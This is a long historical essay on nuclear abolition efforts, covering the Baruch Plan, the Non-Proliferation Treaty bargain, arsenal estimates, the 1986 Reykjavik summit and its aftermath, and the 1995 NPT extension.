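# Nuclear abolition efforts from Reykjavik to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

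## Nuclear disarmament and the system that manages nuclear weapons

Nuclear abolition is the verified elimination of all nuclear weapons, with a lasting ban on rebuilding them. Governments have debated it since 1946, the year after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

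Since the mid-1980s there have been several serious attempts to abolish nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet leaders discussed doing so at a summit in Reykjavik in 1986, former officials later campaigned for "global zero", and in 2017 a large group of states without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty prohibiting them. The weapons still exist, though there are far fewer than in 1986. A set of treaties, doctrines and institutions, referred to here as the managed regime, limits their number, spread and use without abolishing them. Most of what governments have achieved on nuclear weapons belongs to this regime. A similar choice has now come up over artificial intelligence, where some campaigners want the most powerful systems banned and others want them regulated.

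### Arms control, disarmament and abolition

Arms control means agreements that limit weapons or their use while letting states keep them. The most widely used definition, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), comes from a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They began by observing that enemies share some interests, none of which requires anyone to own fewer weapons: avoiding a war that neither wants, keeping down the cost and risk of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes.

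According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the 1972 SALT I agreement froze silos for intercontinental missiles at their existing numbers, 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The ceilings for submarines were higher than what either side already had. The Soviet Union could go from 740 launch tubes to 950 if it dismantled a corresponding number of older launchers.

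Disarmament means getting rid of weapons, but usage varies. NATO treats arms control as the broader term, while *Arms Control Disarmament Diplomacy* (Johnson 2013) gives disarmament the wider meaning because diplomats use it both for the process of reducing and eliminating weapons and for the end-state in which a type of weapon is gone. A government can therefore truthfully describe itself as disarming while intending to keep an arsenal permanently.

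The United States and Russia are in roughly that position. Both are dismantling warheads that their armed forces have retired, but neither is on course to eliminate its arsenal. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a tally that the Federation of American Scientists updates regularly, estimates that Russia dismantles perhaps 50 to 200 warheads a year. Dismantling has also left about 20,000 plutonium cores from old American warheads in storage in Texas. This is why the definition of abolition includes a lasting ban on rebuilding the weapons as well as their removal.

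Nuclear abolition has never gone beyond proposals. The first official one came from the United States in June 1946, when it alone had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once those controls were working. Baruch also insisted, in the speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), that no state be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and setting up controls afterwards, with the veto intact. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union abstained when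 the commission voted on the last day of 1946. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the official American history, treats the plan as dead by early 1947. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode written with AI in mind, considers the failure overdetermined. Stalin was committed to a Soviet bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed a mortal threat to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

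### Deterrence, and why missile defence upsets it

Once both superpowers had nuclear weapons, they relied for their safety on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat works only if the attacker expects the victim to be able to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. A few missiles on a submarine that an enemy cannot find therefore deter far more than a large arsenal that it could quickly destroy on the ground, which may even invite attack.

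All nine nuclear-armed states give priority to keeping a nuclear arsenal. Britain, for instance, always has at least one missile submarine on patrol. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) think this priority may be the most important reason these states keep renewing their arsenals.

The arrangement is itself dangerous because it gives leaders a reason to launch early in a crisis. One missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a different silo, so whichever side fires first might destroy more weapons than it uses, and a side that waits could lose its missiles. For this reason, Russia and the United States have for decades kept part of their forces ready to fire at short notice. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are now on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.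 People who want abolition and people who want better management often agree about this danger but disagree about whether anyone can reduce it to an acceptable level.

Missile defence complicates matters further because it can lead to an arms race. If one side could strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles, and then shoot down the few that came back, the enemy could no longer count on its retaliation. Its obvious remedy would be to build more missiles until some were sure to get through. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) describes this sequence.

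In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union in effect agreed to stay vulnerable to each other. They renounced any defence of their national territory and limited themselves to two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Article V of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972) also bans developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. The ban on space-based defences would matter a great deal at Reykjavik. The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002 to build defences against limited missile attacks.

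### Why allies have a stake

Extended deterrence is a nuclear-armed state's promise to protect allies that have no nuclear weapons. The United States has made this promise to its NATO allies and to Japan, South Korea and Australia. To support it in Europe, Kristensen and colleagues estimate, the United States stores 100 to 120 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly the United Kingdom. Russia has been building the infrastructure to deploy nuclear weapons in Belarus.

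The allies are therefore in an odd position in any debate on abolition, because they have given up nuclear weapons but have planned their defence around another country's. If the United States disarmed, an ally with a stronger neighbour would have to rely on conventional forces, find another protector, or reconsider its decision not to build the bomb. Because of that last possibility, supporters of keeping the promises of protection argue that they hold down the number of nuclear-armed states. Critics reply that the promises also spread dependence on nuclear weapons to countries that own none. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts 42 states that are raising the role of nuclear weapons in their defence, more than four times the number that have any.

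Allies can also never be quite sure that an American president would keep the promise, because doing so would mean risking American cities for the sake of foreign ones. Such doubts tend to produce demands for more visible commitments. Britain announced in 2025 that it would buy 12 aircraft able to carry nuclear bombs and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, although it has its own missile submarines.

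### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the central agreement in the system that manages nuclear weapons. It defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. China first tested a device a little over two years before the cut-off. Every other party joins as a state without nuclear weapons, regardless of what it is able to build. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

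The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), sets different duties for the two groups. The five agree not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The rest agree not to make or acquire any, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that their civil nuclear material stays in civil use. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with access to equipment, materials and know-how.

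This part of the exchange has always been awkward, because much of the technology has both civilian and military uses. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists India and Pakistan among the countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance under an earlier American programme and went on to build weapons. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material. It is a much weaker descendant of the authority Baruch wanted, which would have controlled the production of that material.

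States without nuclear weapons also received Article VI, under which every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith on measures towards "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" and towards "nuclear disarmament". The phrase "at an early date" applies to the arms race, and the article sets no date for disarmament. It requires parties only to negotiate, with no target number of warheads and no body to judge whether they are trying.

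The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets deadlines for inspection agreements but not for disarmament. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to begin negotiating their inspection agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force (or, for states that join later, by the day they join), and to have them in force within eighteen months of starting. The other parties could not easily add a date for disarmament later, since any amendment needs the approval of all five nuclear-weapon states. Their leverage came mostly from the treaty's limited initial term. After 25 years, the parties were to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

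Article VI nonetheless made disarmament a legal duty of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, where before it had been at most a policy. Other states could now hold them to that duty. The American and Soviet governments cited the article in the preamble of the 1972 ABM Treaty.

### How many weapons there are

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986. The total fell to around 22,000 by 2010 and, according to Kristensen and colleagues, to 12,187 at the start of 2026, 83 percent below the peak. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, and the pace has slowed from an average of about 2,000 warheads a year between 1986 and 2010 to about 600 a year since.

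The total number of warheads is still falling, but the number that armed forces could use has begun to rise. This military stockpile stood at 9,745 in January 2026, roughly 130 more than SIPRI had estimated a year earlier, partly because its analysts had revised their view of Russia. The total is falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, which are largely intact and count toward the total until they are taken apart. Kristensen and Korda expect that new production may soon outpace dismantlement.

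| State | Military stockpile | Retired warheads | Total | Direction of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 | Possibly growing |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 | Shrinking slowly |
| China | 620 | 0 | 620 | Growing |
| France | 290 | 80 | 370 | Stable, increase planned |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 0 | 225 | Growing or about to |
| India | 190 | 0 | 190 | Growing |
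| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | 170 | Growing or about to |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | 60 | Growing |
| World | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 | Growing |

China, India and North Korea are clearly expanding their stockpiles. The federation's tally lists the British and Pakistani stockpiles as increasing, while the SIPRI chapter, which shares two of the tally's authors, reports that they were level during 2025 and are likely to grow. Britain raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021. China's build-up gets the most attention, but its stockpile is still about a sixth the size of the American one.

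All these figures are estimates, and the evidence behind them is shrinking. Britain stopped publishing its numbers in 2021, and France announced in early 2026 that it would do the same. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, ending a source of official data. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so analysts base their estimates on the plutonium it could have produced and the aircraft and missiles it could arm with warheads.

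Even so, warhead numbers have fallen since 1986, and Washington and Moscow account for nearly all of the reduction. They had agreed to limit their missiles and missile defences at the height of the Cold War, and when it ended they dismantled tens of thousands of warheads. Yet no nuclear-armed state today has a plan for giving up its last warhead, which raises the question of why limits succeeded repeatedly while elimination did not.

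## The Reykjavik summit, 1986

The United States and the Soviet Union came closest to agreeing on nuclear abolition at Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told each other they would get rid of all their nuclear weapons within ten years. They left without signing anything because they disagreed about where the United States could test missile defences. Both governments' notes of the talks are now public, so historians can follow the negotiation almost sentence by sentence.

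### Gorbachev's plan for abolition by 2000

Gorbachev had proposed abolition nine months earlier, in a letter to Reagan of 14 January 1986 that he made public the next day. His plan had three stages and depended on a ban on weapons in space. In the first stage, lasting five to eight years, the superpowers would halve their strategic weapons (those able to reach each other's territory) and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would join by freezing their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their short-range battlefield weapons and stop testing. From 1995 they would dismantle their remaining weapons, finishing by the end of 1999. Gorbachev also asked for a universal agreement never to bring the weapons back, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2018).

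Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, had ordered his staff to draft the plan in the spring of 1985. The National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, draws on memoirs by the officials involved to explain their reasoning. They thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would give Moscow a propaganda success. If Washington did accept, the Soviet Union would still have its larger conventional forces. Gorbachev was serious about the offer, and because his generals had written it, they could hardly object when he began offering deep cuts.

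The letter divided the Reagan administration. One adviser remembered that Reagan first asked why they should wait until 2000. Secretary of State George Shultz wanted to reply with an American plan for reaching the same goal. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger thought Gorbachev was trying to stop the American missile-defence programme. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary under Weinberger, told colleagues that the president's dream of a world without nuclear weapons was "a disaster, a total delusion". According to Shultz, Perle did not want the National Security Council to discuss the letter, in case Reagan then ordered his officials to plan for abolition.

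Reagan's envoys found most allies hostile too. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, called the proposal dangerous, although the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, supported the goal. In his reply of 22 February, Reagan endorsed abolition in principle but offered to negotiate only on parts of the first stage. Meanwhile, his officials instructed the American negotiators in Geneva to refuse to discuss the later stages. Gorbachev concluded that Washington had dismissed his plan as propaganda, which was largely true of the people around Reagan but not of Reagan himself.

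### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Reagan had announced the missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in March 1983, when he asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". They planned a layered defence that would attack missiles as they rose, coasted through space and fell towards their targets. Hitting a missile soon after launch, before it released its warheads, would probably require weapons in orbit.

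In 1986 the missile defences planned under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) were not close to working. The aim, according to White House talking points from that October quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the summit, was to show by the early 1990s that an effective defence was feasible. Fred Hoffman, an analyst who had led an outside study of SDI for the Pentagon, wrote the same year that a defence of the whole country was "very distant in terms of time".

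The programme also conflicted with the ABM Treaty's ban on space-based defences. The Reagan administration had adopted a "broad" interpretation that allowed a good deal of testing in space. James Goodby, a former American arms negotiator, points out in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* that the treaty's original negotiators, the Senate and the Soviet government all favoured a stricter reading.

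Reagan saw SDI as a complement to disarmament. He compared it to the gas masks people kept after governments had banned chemical weapons, and he offered to share the technology with Moscow. Gorbachev did not believe him, remarking that the United States would not even share milking machines. He feared that SDI would make an American first strike possible, or that the United States could attack with weapons in orbit. His own scientists had told him that SDI probably would not work and that decoys and extra warheads would defeat it cheaply. In March 1986 he told the Politburo, the Soviet ruling committee, that it was time to stop being scared of the programme.

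### The first day and a half

American officials expected little from Reykjavik, which they saw as preparation for a later summit in Washington. According to Shultz's briefing book, the most they could expect was a compromise on ballistic-missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. In *The Reykjavik File*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) compare the American and Soviet papers and conclude that the Americans completely missed Gorbachev's emphasis on eliminating nuclear weapons.

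Gorbachev had strong reasons to want a large agreement. Blanton and Savranskaya report in *Reykjavik* that he told his aides the Soviet Union was at the limit of its capabilities and would lose another round of the arms race. On the first morning he offered to halve strategic weapons, including the heavy Soviet missiles that most worried Washington, and to eliminate both countries' medium-range missiles in Europe. He dropped the demand that British and French missiles count towards the limits. In return he wanted both sides to promise that for ten years they would stay in the ABM Treaty and test space-based defences only in laboratories.

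Experts from both sides worked through the night and settled the main terms of the 50 percent cut, but they made no progress on missile defence. Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American team that its position on testing would require "an exceptional level of trust". The next morning Gorbachev accepted a limit of 100 medium-range warheads in Soviet Asia, which removed another obstacle. However, he was offering a package, and he would not commit to any part of it without an agreement on SDI.

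### The last session

The two leaders added an extra session on the Sunday afternoon, with only their foreign ministers, interpreters and notetakers present. The American notes, available as the State Department's *Cold War* (1986), are in indirect speech, while the Soviet version, in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), is written as dialogue. Savranskaya and Blanton compared the two records and found that they differ in wording and detail but do not directly contradict each other.

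Gorbachev began by reading out a Soviet text. He and Reagan argued over it for an hour, during which Reagan imagined the two of them returning to Iceland in 1996, each with his country's last nuclear missile, and giving a party for the whole world. After a break, Reagan came back with what he called his final effort. By then the Soviet and American texts agreed on much.

| | Soviet text | Final American text |
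|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Work on missile defence | No tests of space-based components outside laboratories | Research, development and testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty" |
| By the end of 1991 | Strategic weapons cut by 50 percent | Strategic weapons cut by 50 percent |
| By the end of 1996 | No strategic weapons | No offensive ballistic missiles |
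| After ten years | Negotiations on what to do next | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise |

Gorbachev asked whether Reagan had left out laboratories on purpose, and Reagan confirmed that he had. Gorbachev then asked why the American text covered all strategic weapons in the first five years but only ballistic missiles in the second five.

Strategic forces consisted of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers, known together as the triad. The United States wanted to abolish ballistic missiles because they arrive within about half an hour and nobody can recall them, which makes them the best weapons for a surprise attack. The Soviet Union reasonably questioned this proposal, since it had concentrated on missiles and had only a limited bomber force. Abolishing ballistic missiles alone would have removed its main strength and left the United States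 with its bombers and cruise missiles.

Reagan replied that he had heard during the break that the Soviets cared mainly about missiles. Shultz suggested eliminating all strategic weapons and also ballistic missiles of every range. Reagan then went further than either side's text. In the Soviet transcript, he asks whether they mean that "all nuclear explosive devices would be eliminated", including bombs, battlefield weapons and cruise missiles. In the American notes, he says it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev answered that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." Reagan proposed that their delegations in Geneva draft a treaty for Gorbachev to sign on a visit to the United States, and Gorbachev agreed.

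Gorbachev then went back to the ABM Treaty, and he and Reagan never returned to abolition in any detail. Gorbachev wanted the word "laboratories" in the text. Without it, he argued, one side could test wherever it liked and still claim to be observing the treaty. Reagan answered that researchers sometimes have to test what they develop outdoors. Before the break, Reagan had suggested leaving the question of what the treaty permitted to their next meeting, and Gorbachev had told him that without settling it there was no package.

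Both men said they could not win support at home for the other's terms. Reagan said right-wing critics were already "kicking his brains out" and that giving way would hurt him badly. Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he gave up missiles while the Americans tested a space defence. When Reagan asked him to agree as a personal favour, Gorbachev replied that he could understand being asked to buy more American grain, but this was a matter of principle. Reagan protested that they were throwing away an agreement over one word.

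Near the end, Gorbachev put his condition a little differently, saying they could sign in two minutes if Reagan would ban work in space. Read literally, that would have allowed outdoor tests on the ground, although in the American notes he then repeats the full Soviet sentence about laboratories. Neither side explored the difference. The Soviet transcript closes with Reagan saying to Gorbachev that the Soviet leader had probably never wanted an agreement, a remark that the American notetaker left out.

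### What "laboratories" meant

Reagan thought that accepting the word meant surrendering SDI. He had promised the public not to give it up, and had already agreed to delay deployment for ten years. He also regarded the Soviet sentence as an amendment to the ABM Treaty, since it would have settled the argument over the treaty's meaning in Moscow's favour. The sentence would still have allowed some outdoor work on missile defence. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*, which reproduces the texts, the Soviet side still accepted tests of the fixed, land-based systems that the treaty allowed.

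Gorbachev was worried about the end of the ten years, when the Soviet Union would have dismantled its missiles and the United States might have a tested defence ready to deploy. Reagan argued that a defence could threaten nobody once there were no missiles to stop, but this holds only as long as nobody rebuilds them. If the agreement broke down, a country with a working defence could rearm more safely than a country without one, so Gorbachev had reason to worry even if the Americans were not planning a first strike. Reagan's offer to share the technology would have met this concern if Gorbachev had believed it. Blanton and Savranskaya point out that no member of Reagan's cabinet thought the United States could or would share it.

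The laboratory limit would probably have hindered SDI little in practice. Goodby judges that the prospects for an effective missile defence would have been much the same whether Reagan accepted the limit or Gorbachev dropped it. There was nothing to deploy in 1986, and scientists would have had plenty to do in ten years of laboratory research. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, later regretted recommending that Nancy Reagan stay at home. He came to think that if she had been in Iceland, her husband might have stayed another day or two and made a deal.

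### The retreat from abolition

Reagan gave up the ten-year goal four days after the summit. In a memorandum titled *Why We Can't Commit to Eliminating All Nuclear Weapons Within 10 Years*, his national security adviser, John Poindexter, urged him to stop discussing the goal and return to the written American proposal, which covered only ballistic missiles. Poindexter argued that without nuclear weapons, peace in Europe would depend on conventional forces alone, as it had on the eve of the Second World War, and that the Soviet Union had larger conventional forces. On the morning of 16 October, Poindexter wrote on his copy, "President read and agreed."

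Thatcher had already telephoned Reagan. As Poindexter summarised the call, she feared that Soviet forces could sweep across Europe if the West gave up its nuclear weapons, and she reminded Reagan that her domestic opponents were the ones calling for abolition. She wrote in her memoirs that hearing how far the Americans had been willing to go felt like "an earthquake beneath my feet". Britain also had its own arsenal to protect, and Thatcher agreed with Churchill that an independent deterrent was the only way for a smaller country to match the power of a larger one.

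On 3 November Reagan signed a secret order, which the Office of the Historian has printed in full as *National Security Decision Directive 250*. Its account of Reykjavik does not mention the conversation about eliminating all nuclear weapons. The goal was now a world without ballistic missiles, in which the United States would keep bombers and cruise missiles, continue nuclear deterrence and maintain its nuclear protection of NATO. Reagan asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, for a plan to achieve this by 1996 without increasing risk or exceeding planned military spending.

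The Soviet position was softening. On 30 October, within three weeks of the summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the United States could test missile defences in the air and at test sites on the ground, but not in space. This was a real concession, though Savranskaya and Blanton seem to overstate it when they think Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula, because testing in space was the part Reagan had most wanted to keep. The CIA's *Soviet Statements on SDI Since Reykjavik* describes public hints of the same flexibility. When Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze took the new position to Vienna on 5 November, the Americans would not discuss it.

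The Joint Chiefs gave Reagan their first reactions on 19 December. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting*, General John Wickham of the Army estimated that strengthening the ground forces in time would cost $180 billion. He said that a week of combat used about $14 billion of the Army's supplies, and that the forces in Europe had enough for about six weeks, half of what they needed. General Paul Kelley of the Marine Corps warned that the promise to protect allies had "really depended on ballistic missiles". Reagan assured the Chiefs that he was not living in a dream world. He also told them that the Soviets had brought up the idea of eliminating all nuclear weapons at Reykjavik. Gorbachev had proposed it in January, but both records of the final session show Reagan raising it.

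The Chiefs' final report reached Reagan in April 1987 under a covering memorandum by Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci. The Chiefs had concluded that eliminating ballistic missiles by 1996 would mean accepting either greater risk or higher spending. Keeping the risk constant would take about $390 billion beyond planned spending, more than the country's annual defence budget. Carlucci's *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles* gives their breakdown: $139 billion for bombers, cruise missiles and other nuclear forces, $110 billion for defences against Soviet attack, and $138 billion for conventional forces. The Chiefs recommended deferring the goal and concentrating on the 50 percent cut. Carlucci advised doing no further work on a world without ballistic missiles unless Moscow showed interest, and Reagan approved.

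These figures depended heavily on how the Chiefs defined risk. Alton Keel, who briefly ran the National Security Council staff between Poindexter and Carlucci, had warned about this in December in *Initial JCS Report on Eliminating Ballistic Missiles*. He wrote that the Chiefs were requiring American forces to be able to inflict as much damage on the Soviet Union as before. That requirement made large purchases of new weapons almost inevitable and took little account of the safety gained by removing Soviet missiles. But the estimate covered giving up only one type of nuclear weapon. The Chiefs never estimated the cost of the complete elimination that Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed, which would have put a heavier burden on conventional forces.

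By then the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened Reagan. In November 1986 it emerged that his officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Poindexter resigned, and Reagan's approval ratings fell sharply. Blanton and Savranskaya count the scandal among the main reasons the opportunity was lost. James Graham Wilson, the State Department historian who compiled the newly released American papers, writes in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (2025) that he does not know whether the scandal kept Reagan from overcoming the Chiefs' objections. It cannot explain why Reagan dropped the abolition proposal, since he had agreed to do so more than two weeks before the story broke. Poindexter had written the memorandum against abolition, so the administration did not lose an advocate of it when he resigned.

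### Did one word prevent abolition?

Reagan's complaint about a single word has shaped how people remember Reykjavik. If Gorbachev had dropped the word, the two leaders would have signed a short statement and told their delegations to write a treaty. The delegations would still have had to settle nearly all the issues that make abolition difficult.

Verification was the largest gap. Neither side's final text mentioned inspections, although Gorbachev had accepted them on Soviet territory in principle, a major change in Soviet policy. Satellites can count missile silos, but a warhead is small enough to hide in an ordinary building. Poindexter told Reagan that verifying the end of ballistic missiles would be "child's play" compared with verifying the end of all nuclear weapons, and that after abolition a country that revealed a hidden stockpile could coerce the United States. Reagan did not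 ask for a verification plan until November, and then only for missiles. The American military also objected to foreign inspectors, which delayed the treaty on strategic weapons for years, according to Blanton and Savranskaya.

Gorbachev's January plan had called for Britain, France and China to join from 1990, but they had not agreed to anything, and the Reykjavik texts covered only the United States and the Soviet Union. In a January 1987 paper that Wilson describes, the CIA predicted that Britain and France would keep opposing even the elimination of American and Soviet ballistic missiles. China had long called for abolition, but the analysts expected it to be alarmed at the prospect of joining such an agreement, because its deterrent against the Soviet Union consisted entirely of missiles. Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa, which Poindexter listed as potential nuclear powers, did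 not come up in the final session.

The allies could not veto an American treaty, but their objections mattered because the United States had promised to defend them with nuclear weapons. Most had opposed the January plan, and Reagan had not consulted them before going beyond it in Iceland. In December he told the Joint Chiefs that after the summit he had promised Thatcher serious negotiations on chemical and conventional weapons before the last missiles were eliminated. This would have added a second negotiation as complicated as the first.

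Any treaty also needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate. SALT II, an earlier agreement on strategic weapons, had gone unratified since 1979, and the conservatives whom Reagan feared in Iceland would have led the opposition to a much larger one. Savranskaya and Blanton think overwhelming public support, in Europe and in the two countries themselves, would have countered that opposition. They may be right that a signed statement would have been hard to disown. Backing away from it would have hurt Reagan politically much more than quietly backing away from something he had said in private.

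An agreement about laboratories would therefore have made deep cuts more likely, and perhaps quicker, but it is hard to see how it could have produced abolition by 1996. Among senior American officials, only Reagan and Shultz had shown much interest in that goal, and Reagan did not resist when his adviser asked him to give it up.

### The treaties that followed

The cuts discussed in Iceland survived because Gorbachev stopped insisting on a package that included limits on SDI. In late February 1987 the Politburo considered a separate agreement on medium-range missiles. When the defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, brought up the British and French missiles that would remain, Gorbachev told him that there would be no war with Britain or France, according to notes published by the National Security Archive. Two days later Gorbachev offered the Americans a separate treaty on medium-range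 missiles, without any limit on SDI.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington in December 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, wherever they were based. By the 1991 deadline they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, with inspectors from each country watching the other's work. No earlier agreement had abolished a whole class of nuclear weapon. The treaty did not require either country to destroy the warheads, so both could remove them and keep the nuclear material.

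The 50 percent cut took longer. In July 1991 Gorbachev and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Reagan had used the same ceilings as planning assumptions in his directive of November 1986. Each country had started with a little over 10,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, so the reduction was closer to 40 percent. The rules also undercounted bomber weapons, since an aircraft carrying several bombs counted as one warhead. The United States and Russia completed the cuts in December 2001.

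START I expired in 2009. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of developing and deploying a cruise missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied the accusation. Since then, no treaty has barred either country from building the missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed to destroy.

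## The disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1995 to 2026

Reagan and Gorbachev never put their ten-year goal into a treaty. The only binding promise to disarm that the United States or the Soviet Union had made was in Article VI of the NPT, which sets no deadline. The other parties had one real chance to attach conditions to that promise, in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended. Instead they made the treaty permanent in exchange for political promises, and they have spent the three decades since trying to get the nuclear-weapon states to keep those promises.

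### The extension decision of 1995

Under Article X, a majority of the parties could make the treaty permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The treaty would have lapsed after a single fixed period. A series of periods could have continued indefinitely, but each renewal might have required a new vote. Many governments unhappy with the pace of disarmament preferred a series, because the nuclear-weapon states would have had to defend their record before every vote.

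The approaching decision brought concessions before the conference opened. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over it, describes them in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (2023), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The United States had stopped nuclear testing and agreed to negotiate a permanent ban, and it gave up its demand for a right to leave the ban after ten years. Britain and France stopped insisting on a right to test in exceptional circumstances. Less than a week before the conference opened, the Security Council adopted a resolution on protecting states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack.

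South Africa, which had dismantled its own small arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991, proposed the compromise. Du Preez (2026), one of its delegates, recalls in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* that officials first recommended extending the treaty for renewable 15-year periods, each needing a positive vote. Deputy President Thabo Mbeki overruled them two weeks before the conference. He thought the treaty too important to put at risk and asked for a set of disarmament principles to accompany a permanent extension.

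On 11 May the conference adopted three decisions and a resolution without a vote. The first decision strengthened the treaty's review conferences, the second set out principles and a "programme of action", and the third extended the treaty indefinitely. The second decision, reproduced in NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995), called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. It also called, without setting dates, for early negotiations to end the production of fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs) and for "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals, with elimination as the ultimate goal.

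The resolution, which the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored, called on every state in the Middle East to join the treaty and work towards a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. It did not name Israel. Kimball and Rydell (2020) judge in *The NPT in 1995* that the conference could not have avoided a vote without the resolution, because the Arab states had long sought such a zone. The extension was legally binding, whereas the principles and the new review process were only politically binding.

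### Did permanence give away the leverage?

Several governments said that day that they had made a bad bargain, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Malaysia's delegate said the decision gave the nuclear-weapon states "carte blanche" and complained that they had refused to accept deadlines. Nigeria's delegate predicted that it would remove the urge to negotiate quickly. Egypt objected that Israel's neighbours had accepted permanent obligations while Israel had accepted none. Malaysia and others had proposed 25-year periods, which would have kept the treaty in force while giving its parties a regular chance to judge the five nuclear-weapon states.

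They also doubted that most governments really wanted permanence. Canada's motion for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors, well above the roughly 90 votes needed, but Malaysia and Nigeria thought a free or secret vote would have gone differently. Du Preez agrees, and cites a survey by two campaign groups that found at most 73 delegations in favour of an unconditional indefinite extension. A government's decision to sponsor a motion is probably better evidence than a survey of speeches. Still, Dhanapala was not certain of the result, because Mexico had a rival motion that attached disarmament measures to the extension and appealed to many sponsors of Canada's motion.

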